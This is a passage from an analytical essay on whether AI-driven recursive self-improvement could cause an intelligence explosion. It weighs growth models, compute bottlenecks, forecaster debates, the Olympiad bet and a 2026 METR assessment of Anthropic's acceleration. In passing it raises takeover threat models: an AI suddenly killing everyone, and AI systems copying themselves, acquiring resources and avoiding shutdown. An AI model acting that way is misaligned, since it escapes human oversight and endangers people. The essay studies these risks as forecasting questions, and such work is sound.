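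Current measurements are too rough for such a comparison. A newsletter post for Epoch AI gives a best guess that the computing power needed to train a system to a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. That range puts the doubling time between two months and a year, so nobody would notice an 11 per cent change from one doubling to the next. The task is somewhat easier if the errors are consistent, because an error that affects every measurement in the same way doesn't hide a change between them.

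### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI systems take over, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Across many kinds of algorithm, efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28 per cent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing one by the other gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson tell readers to treat this figure with great caution, and put it beside estimates for particular fields, most of them from Epoch AI:

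| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a common type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider computer vision the most relevant of the individual fields, and its 90 per cent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. But this estimate is based on the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers in the toy model depends on the compute needed to run one. It also measures research effort by the number of human researchers, as if they were all equally good.

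After allowing for improvements that these studies miss, Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers' computing power grew every year and they might have found much less without that growth. The threshold of 1 lies inside that range, so someone who accepts their estimate should not be confident that r is above 1 or that it is below 1.

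### When compute runs short

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. A million of them sharing the chips a thousand people once used would have plenty of ideas but would wait a long time to test them. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Lorries and drivers have an elasticity near zero, since a second driver adds little if there is only one lorry. A high elasticity would mean researchers could make up for scarce compute by designing better experiments.

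A common formula for research effort, with equal weights on compute (C) and labour (L), is

effort = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ (rho) means an elasticity below 1. Suppose C and L both start at 1, and L then grows without limit while C stays fixed. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and effort can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). This ceiling is 2⁵, or 32, when ρ is −0.2, and 2 when ρ is −1. If the speed of progress is proportional to effort, even unlimited AI researchers would speed it up no more than 32-fold in the first case and twofold in the second.

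| Research labour grows | ρ = 0 (elasticity 1) | ρ = −0.2 (elasticity 0.83) | ρ = −1 (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 900-fold | 30-fold | 10-fold | 2-fold |
| Without limit | No ceiling | 32-fold | 2-fold |

The values in the first two columns are similar for a tenfold increase in labour but very different for an unlimited one. We will therefore learn little about the effects of very large increases from experience with modest ones.

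If the elasticity is below 1, progress must eventually slow down, because effort has a ceiling but ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that progress can avoid this slowdown only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

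Progress could still speed up for a while first. Suppose r would be 2.4 if labour were the only input, and ρ is −0.2. Doubling times would shrink until labour had grown about fivefold, and then lengthen. Someone who saw only the first two doublings would wrongly predict an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of four developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. If a developer buys much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, that suggests compute and employees can replace each other. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would impose no ceiling.

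Their other model measured compute by how many experiments it allowed at close to the scale of the largest systems. Those experiments had become more expensive because the systems had grown faster than compute had become cheaper. In this model, the estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but zero is well within the margin of error. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

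The data provide little basis for choosing between the models. There were only 27 observations, one per developer per year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As they admit, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments stayed constant, which could badly distort the second estimate.

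### Experiments on the bottleneck

Eth and Davidson give reasons to think that AI researchers could work around a shortage of compute. More efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. Researchers can also replace some large experiments with small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth as much compute.

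But some discoveries give their full benefit only at large scale. Epoch AI describes experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM when training used 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient when it used 30 times more. A study that tracked the field as training runs grew would have counted this increase as software progress, although nobody had invented anything new in between. If much past progress was of this kind, it would stop once compute stopped growing, and r for a fixed stock of chips would be lower than estimates from historical data.

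Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, but the experiments used at most 1/100,000 as many operations. Epoch AI also notes that AI systems improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the likely reason. It would like to see similar experiments at larger scales, with separate tests of data's contribution.

A more direct test would be to give research teams different compute budgets at random and compare how much each team improves the same software. If a team has a tenth of the usual compute and the same number of people, the formula with equal weights gives these speeds:

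- elasticity 2.58: 46 per cent of normal
- elasticity 1: 32 per cent
- elasticity 0.83: 28 per cent
- elasticity 0.5: 18 per cent

A moderately large trial could tell the first from the last. It would have trouble telling 1 from 0.83, even though only one of them implies a ceiling. So far the evidence is mostly opinion. For example, researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, guessed that they would work 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute.

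The ceiling also rises if AI systems help to supply more compute. There are three types of intelligence explosion, depending on how much of the work AI takes over. In the first, the software type, AI systems improve only algorithms and data. In the second they also design better chips, and in the third they also build the factories and produce the chips. Chip research has had high returns. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending halved the cost of computation five to seven times, though Forethought says his estimates may be somewhat too high. But factories take years to build, so the second and third types should start more slowly, and outsiders could see the factories being built in the third.

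### How much progress in a year?

Davidson and Tom Houlden turned the growth equation into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine that a developer replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and that its compute then stays constant. Three uncertain quantities largely determine the result:

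- The initial speed-up in software progress is between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8.
- The value of r just after automation is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

They ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of the runs, more than three years of AI progress at recent rates happened in less than one year, and in about 20 per cent, more than ten years of progress did. They attribute half of recent progress to software and hold compute constant, so fitting three years of total progress into one year requires six years of software progress.

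That 60 per cent includes outcomes in which there is no intelligence explosion. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, developers would get eight years of software progress in one year. That counts as four years of overall progress, enough for the three-year forecast to come true without any further acceleration.

Davidson and Houlden also put the probability that progress speeds up after the initial jump at about 60 per cent, but this figure follows from the range they chose for r. If they had centred the range on 0.9 instead of 1.2, the probability would have been about 45 per cent. They reached 1.2 by adjusting the 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, and raised it again for improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it three times, twice because the hardware would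 be fixed and once because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. If they had left out only the doubling, r would have been about 0.6. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

The typical acceleration in their model is also very gentle. They assume that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work and that compute is a constraint, which changes the formula to

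next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

with p at about 0.3. The threshold is still 1, but with r at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. As software approaches its limits, r falls, and after efficiency has grown by a few factors of ten, progress starts to slow. In a typical run, an observer would notice a sudden jump in speed but might have trouble telling whether progress was still accelerating afterwards.

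Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* was much less definite about speed. Davidson and Houlden report that he expected an explosion to last "months or years, or days or seconds". A year is about 30 million times as long as a second, so this range rules out little except a process lasting many decades.

Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, economic growth and human evolution. Natural selection made human brains three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and people went on to build cities and spacecraft. He took this as a sign that returns on better minds do not shrink quickly, at least over that range. This is some evidence against the fizzle, but human evolution happened only once and didn't involve minds redesigning themselves. Davidson and Houlden rely instead on recent machine learning, where there is more to measure, though their estimate of how far software can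 improve is largely guesswork.

### The time per generation

Taken literally, the growth equation gives infinite efficiency at a definite date whenever r is above 1. In August 2026 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord showed, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. AI systems have to design, train and test a successor before it can contribute, which takes time.

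Suppose each generation takes six months and squares the capability of the one before. Starting from 2, capability reaches 4 after six months, then 16, then 256, and 65,536 after two years. The doubling time shrinks from six months to three, then to six weeks, then to three weeks. Capability is still finite at every date, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. Earlier economic models left out this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord thinks we should expect it by default if progress accelerates.

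Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generations get shorter quickly enough. Halving each time would be quick enough. If they instead take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the generation), they still shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. Ord thinks a minimum generation time would stop this kind of growth long before infinity. A program can rewrite the instructions around an AI model in seconds, but pre-training (the main stage of training) takes months, and a new technology for printing chips might take decades to develop.

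He sketches what a process with a minimum generation time might look like. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It speeds up as AI systems take over the research and generations get shorter. Once generations reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off. An observer would see growth rates rise for a while and then stop rising while progress was still very fast.

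Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also takes this delay into account, and borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

R = share of gains that reach the next system × boost to research from those gains / rate at which research gets harder

If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation, and if R is below 1, the effect fades. Suppose the boost is 1.5 times the rate at which research gets harder, but only 60 per cent of it remains after testing and human review. R is then 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If better review raises the share to 80 per cent, R rises to 1.2, even though the AI systems are no more capable than before.

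The delay also limits the speed. With R at 1.2 and six months per generation, the extra progress from an improvement can grow by at most 20 per cent every six months, so it takes almost two years to double, however much money the developer spends. Developers also learn from each other. If two developers each have an R of 0.7 alone, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, their joint R is 1.1 (ignoring delays).

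Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. A developer can make rapid progress by hiring more people and buying more chips while R is below 1. R can also pass 1 well before anyone notices an acceleration. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because returns could always change later. He counts a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

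The choice of scale can also mislead. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a system could reliably complete every kind of task in the test, however long the task. Ord points out that such a system might still learn more slowly than a person or lack creativity, and that another system might do the same tasks with far less compute.

### Where the models disagree

The models give different probabilities to things people could measure, though some of the data are available only inside AI companies. Ord suggests requiring developers to report their generation times.

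| What to measure | If progress keeps speeding up | If it slows or settles at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software doubling time after AI systems take over research | Drops, then keeps shrinking | Drops, then stays the same or gets longer |
| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort, with compute fixed | More than 1 | 1 or fewer |
| Speed of research teams with a tenth of the usual compute | Around half of normal, if the elasticity is 2.58 | Around a fifth of normal, if the elasticity is 0.5 |
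| Efficiency gains at a fixed training budget | Continue | Dry up unless budgets grow |
| Time before an improvement helps to build the next system | Keeps falling | Reaches a minimum |
| Burtsev's R across successive generations | Stays above 1 | Falls below 1 |

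## Have believers and sceptics predicted different things?

Most of these measurements become possible only after AI systems have taken over much of the research. But believers and sceptics have argued in public since 2008 and have made predictions about ordinary AI progress. If the believers understand intelligence better than their critics, that should have helped them predict what has happened since.

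### One project or the whole economy

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky expected what he called "FOOM", in which one AI improves itself within weeks or hours until it is far more intelligent than anything else in the world. He thought a few deep insights might be enough to start it. Hanson expected many projects to improve gradually and borrow from each other, as in most industries.

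Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that an economy with machine intelligence would grow very quickly compared with today's. They disagreed about whether a single machine would pull ahead or the whole economy would accelerate together, so their debate was between two versions of the intelligence explosion.

In 2023 a blogger searched the 700 or so pages of the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson for predictions that events had since tested. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the two men by whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened, which is an informal likelihood ratio.

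| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or simulations of scanned brains? | AI | Simulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
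| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a good design do without accumulated human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Yes, about ten | No, from many small ones | Probably Hanson |

Yudkowsky argued that even two AI systems with the same design would store their knowledge in forms foreign to each other. Hanson replied that new technologies start in many forms and then converge on one, which makes sharing easier. By 2023 most leading systems used the same design, the transformer, and developers routinely reused parts of one network in another. They could also combine two image generators derived from the same model by averaging the numbers inside them.

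Yudkowsky did worst on computing power. He guessed that a 2008 desktop, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. AlexNet, the image-recognition system usually credited with starting the deep-learning boom in 2012, succeeded largely because its developers ran a much bigger network on graphics chips. The computing power used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020. Yudkowsky has since said that progress needed so much hardware because of the researchers' limitations, not because computer science requires it. That might be true, and no number of failed attempts to write a human-level program for an old desktop could rule it out. But his view also gave people reason to expect that progress would not depend on ever-larger computers, and that was wrong.

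The evidence is mixed on whether AI needs human knowledge to become highly capable. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google's DeepMind, learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. Hanson thought it very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without human knowledge. Large language models are far more general than AlphaGo Zero, and their developers train them on a significant fraction of everything people have written. This supports Hanson's view, unless a later and more capable kind of AI turns out to need much less human writing.

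Each man can find some support for his view. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might contain too little information or have it in the wrong format, but in 2023 he still thought a lone runaway machine very improbable. Yudkowsky says that reality has turned out even further from Hanson's view than he himself had argued. His example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do many kinds of task despite its simple design. He remembers arguing in the debate that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". The reviewer searched the book but could not find that argument, or any clear prediction that simple designs would generalise widely. A reader of the review concluded that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still dispute how it turned out after its time has passed.

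Hanson comes out somewhat ahead, on a small number of points that one person chose and scored. The spread of improvements between projects is evidence against a solitary AI in a basement racing past everyone else, but not against all the projects accelerating together, because neither man's view of sharing implied that progress would stay slow. Nobody could score the main disagreement, over whether an AI's self-improvement would take hours or decades and whether its rivals would keep up, because no AI system had begun to improve itself without human help.

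### Exponential effort, linear progress

François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher then at Google, doubted the idea in his November 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". Crivello quotes its main points in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist, because a brain works only as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He also argued that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do and that most of what we know lies outside any one person's brain, so a better brain alone would not achieve much.

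Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better tools for making more discoveries. Yet he thought exponentially growing effort had produced only linear progress. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expected this to continue, with AI helping human intelligence to increase at a linear pace.

Yudkowsky answered within days, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural effects. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of how a human would look to a chimpanzee, and that the civilisation of 2017 would have seemed magical in 1517. He also mentioned AI's rapid recent progress at Go, but conceded that nothing like a self-improving AI had been involved. Go therefore showed that abilities can grow quickly, which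 would be less likely if Chollet's essay were right, but it didn't show that recursive self-improvement causes such growth.

Linear progress from exponential effort sounds like an observation that should separate the two sides. As with chess ratings, though, it depends on the unit of progress. Suppose that research effort doubles every decade and a field advances by one unit every decade:

effort: 1, 2, 4, 8

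ability, if a unit is a fixed amount: 1, 2, 3, 4

ability, if a unit is a doubling: 1, 2, 4, 8

In the first case, raising ability from 1 to 2 takes one doubling of effort, from 2 to 4 takes two, and from 4 to 8 would take four. The returns to research, r, fall from 1 to 1/2 and then to 1/4, so an explosion could not last. In the second case, r stays at 1, the threshold for an explosion. If each decade brought two doublings of ability, a graph of doublings against time would still be a straight line, but r would be 2 and progress would explode once AI systems did the research.

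Chollet's prediction of a linear pace is almost impossible to refute, because he was thinking of the importance of discoveries, which has no agreed unit. His denial of general intelligence is easier to test, and the correlated benchmark scores of language models are evidence against it. Chollet could reply that developers trained these models on the products of human culture, where he said most of our intelligence lies. Hanson made the same point about accumulated knowledge, and on that point both sceptics forecast better than Yudkowsky did.

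### Four years or no warning

Hanson's side of the argument needed a new advocate, partly because Hanson expected simulated brains to arrive before AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, took that role. In "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), Christiano argued that AI would change the world a great deal before the end of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. As a test of this view, he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year.

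A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the usual rate. Yudkowsky was willing to argue that this would never happen. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker systems from having much effect. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months.

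These predictions are definite and opposite, but ordinary growth is consistent with both for as long as it lasts. Four years of growth at 19 per cent would prove Yudkowsky wrong, but if he is right, nobody will survive to confirm it.

Christiano's basic argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but did not agree that the mediocre one would come years earlier. He again cited Fermi's reactor, which was just short of a self-sustaining reaction only an hour before it reached one. He added that chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

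The forecaster Ajeya Cotra found that Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views were closer than they sounded. In a conversation with them, she recalled that Yudkowsky had allowed anything from two hours to a couple of years for the step from subhuman to superhuman AI. Christiano thought two years was plausible but ruled out two hours. Both accepted that an AI able to make the step in two years would exist before one able to do it in two hours, but they disagreed about whether the slower AI would exist more than two years earlier. Christiano pictured the time an AI would need falling smoothly, by half each year, while Yudkowsky pictured a threshold below which an AI would never make the step, however long it ran.

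### Why they could hardly find a bet

When Yudkowsky said he was worried because he expected advanced AI to differ from other technologies, Christiano replied, "it doesn't seem like you have any short-term predictions about AI being different". This resembles the complaint that "more intelligent" predicts nothing. Yudkowsky's view did imply something about the last stage before superhuman AI, but he didn't think he could use it to predict when that stage would begin or what the years before it would look like.

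They couldn't even agree about the past. Christiano worked out how far ahead of the trend AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, had been at Go. By DeepMind's figures it was about 3,200 rating points stronger than the best program of 2012, and programs had been improving by about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress in about 5 years, or 11 years ahead of schedule

After allowing for better hardware and an inflated rating scale, he settled on about ten years. He agreed this was a big jump but said it happened because few people had invested in Go before. He thought jumps become rarer as a technology becomes more important and attracts more money. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs can always find a measure that makes the past look smooth.

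Christiano's explanation of the jump does predict that jumps should be smaller in areas where companies already spend heavily. Later that year, in another conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky offered EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from far less play than its predecessors, as a possible counterexample. DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same problem, so the reported results, if true, seemed to him to refute Christiano's view. In the same conversation he counted a different result as an "iota" of evidence for Christiano. To settle such cases, they would have had to agree beforehand how large a jump was too large and how much investment was a lot.

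Yudkowsky also listed some events he considered likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning 10 million dollars a year and someone spending 10 trillion dollars to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers either, but he put more probability on less extreme versions, such as training runs costing a billion dollars. He remarked, though, that events rarely refute a worldview and usually only weaken it a little.

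### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one disagreement that later events would settle. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems over two days. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) defines the question as whether an AI built before the contest would achieve a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the same time limits as the students. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16 per cent or more, and Christiano put it at 8 per cent. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for this.

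Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their reputations rather than money. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour would be 0.16/0.08 = 2, or 3 decibans. If none did, the ratio in Christiano's favour would be 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.1, or 0.4 decibans. Yudkowsky could gain much more than he could lose because both men thought a gold medal improbable.

Christiano also said in advance that if an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a "hard", or sudden, takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. Since he gave gold an 8 per cent chance, to be consistent he would have to lower his probability of a hard takeoff to about 28 per cent if no AI won (0.08 × 50 + 0.92 × 28 ≈ 30). He would also have to think gold was 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as it would be otherwise.

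That ratio seems too high, because someone could expect a gold medal without expecting an intelligence explosion. Christiano described the bet mainly as a test of his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in, and said he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. One reader guessed 30 per cent simply because mathematics seemed easier for machines than most people thought. Another took Yudkowsky's side for what he believed were different reasons.

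In July 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its experimental models had reached the gold-medal standard. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said the model had worked under the students' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google announced the same score two days later. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

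Before the contest, Christiano explained on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, how he would judge the result. He would give no credit for partly correct solutions, would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and would not count a system that its developers had adjusted after seeing the problems. A reader commented below the original bet that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed the result, which meant Yudkowsky had won.

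Solving the hardest problem would have been stronger evidence, but neither system did. By Christiano's rule, the hardest that year was the sixth, a combinatorics problem. The 2025 contest also happened to suit AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), an Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had a single extremely hard one and five that were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve. Christiano had foreseen this kind of luck, as he thought that geometry and a few other mechanical kinds of problem might be enough for a gold medal in one or two years out of ten.

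Still, he admitted before the contest that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected over those four years. So the bet showed that he had misjudged the pace of AI progress, but it showed very little about what will happen when AI systems do the research. In any case, 3 decibans is a small amount of evidence, and some readers thought even that was too much because each man had spent only a few hours on his estimate.

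### A scenario with dates

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, makes the kind of definite predictions that critics ask believers for. It describes unreliable AI agents in 2025 and, by early 2026, AI assistants that make algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. In the scenario, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. Some of its authors thought a slower pace was more likely.

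A sceptic who expected existing trends to continue would also have predicted better agents and higher benchmark scores in 2025, though perhaps not such high ones. In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They found that the numerical measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

At 65 per cent of the planned speed, the scenario would take 49 months instead of 32 to get from its publication to superintelligence, which would then arrive in the middle of 2029. But the scenario's pace depends increasingly on AI systems doing research, and they were supposed to be doing little of it in 2025. The grade therefore tests how well the authors extrapolated trends. It is evidence against their dates, but progress could have run at 65 per cent of the planned speed whether an intelligence explosion starts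 two years late or never happens.

### Asking both sides what would change their minds

One pair of debaters might just have been bad at finding bets. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tried the same thing with 22 people in 2023 and published the results as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024). Half were AI experts worried about the technology. The other half were sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 was 20 per cent, while the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

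The two groups worked together to find questions that would have answers by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points between them by only about 1 point, or 5 per cent.

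That is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising answer could have a larger effect. People can also worry about extinction without expecting an intelligence explosion. Even so, it is a poor result for people who were trying hard to find evidence that would bring them together. They agreed much more about the next thousand years, over which the worried group gave AI a 40 per cent chance of severely harming humanity and the sceptics gave it 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might come, and the sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly.

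The institute's more recent figures show that experts and superforecasters can disagree very little about dates. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (2026) reports that the median member of the institute's expert panel gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. To meet the definition, an AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Medians also don't show the views of the people at either end, who do most of the arguing about explosions.

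AI researchers show a similar pattern. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI systems get better at programming, take over parts of research and finally run whole projects. Their predictions diverged only after that. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear route to automated research. Academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that growth would be explosive, although only two of the 25 researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

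Each side had an explanation for the other's views. People at the companies said they had watched one sceptical argument after another fail. Some of the doubters replied that companies have to impress investors and that believers choose to work there. Both explanations could be true, and neither shows who is right. We also can't infer from the interviews how common each view is, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found many of them through recommendations, and deliberately sought a range of opinions.

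Eight interviewees mentioned programming ability, often measured by METR's time horizons, as evidence that would change their minds. Five mentioned demonstrations such as success in mathematics competitions or the discovery of a new algorithm. Three wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive, or something similar. The first two kinds of evidence can show that automated research is getting closer, but someone who expects research to become steadily harder can accept every such result and still expect no explosion. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good ideas for them, and many expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Measuring that ability would be more useful, since sceptics who think ideas are the obstacle would have to expect low scores.

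### Telling them apart before it happens

The rival views predict different things before anyone has built a superintelligence, but the differences are small until AI systems can carry out research without people. Christiano expected such systems to exist for years while still being slow at research. In the fastest takeoff he found plausible, AI output doubles once a year until AI systems take over, then in six months, then in three. Yudkowsky thought a slow period was possible but didn't assume there would be one. If AI systems run whole research projects by themselves and nothing dramatic has happened two years later, that will be strong evidence against the kind of threshold he described. Christiano would expect doubling times to shrink during those two years, whereas a sceptic like Chollet would expect them not to.

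Outsiders can use this test only if they can see the results. Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best systems for programming and research to themselves. If Yudkowsky's two-hour version is correct, there will also be no slow period to observe.

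## Do the measurements of 2026 show an intelligence explosion?

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was probably the main reason. Some readers concluded that fully automated AI research was close. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that a naive extrapolation would put full automation less than a year away.

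Discussions of such findings often run three claims together:

- Automation: AI systems do much of the work of AI research.
- Speed-up: AI progress is faster as a result.
- Explosion: progress keeps getting faster, because each more capable system speeds it up further.

Automation doesn't imply a speed-up. If AI systems replaced every researcher but worked at the same pace, a developer would save on salaries and progress would go on as before. A speed-up doesn't imply an explosion either, since AI might double the pace of progress and never raise it again. Suppose an index of capability rose by 10 points a year before AI systems began to help. The yearly gains afterwards might be:

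| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A lasting twofold speed-up | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| An explosion | 20 | 40 | 80 |

After one year, a lasting speed-up and an explosion look the same on a graph, because both lines have bent upwards. Later, the line for a speed-up runs straight at its new, steeper slope, while the line for an explosion keeps getting steeper.

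A slope could rise for several years without an explosion, because people take time to learn how to use AI tools. A company might work 1.3 times as fast in the first year, 1.7 times in the second and twice as fast from then on. In an explosion, progress would keep accelerating after AI had taken over the work, which requires returns to research above 1.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on data that outsiders had never seen. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, and internal surveys. They also held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time.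 METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged the pace of progress to be around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

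That wider range makes sense because the result depends on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's early scores understated what its models could do, making the later rise look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

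The figure of 1.9 is also an average over a year, and it doesn't show how the pace changed during that year. Anthropic's pace might have jumped to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there. It might also have climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8, which gives the same average. Halfway through the year, the two paths would differ by less than three months' worth of progress at the old rate. In the following year they would come apart:

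steady at 1.9: 1.9 years' worth of progress

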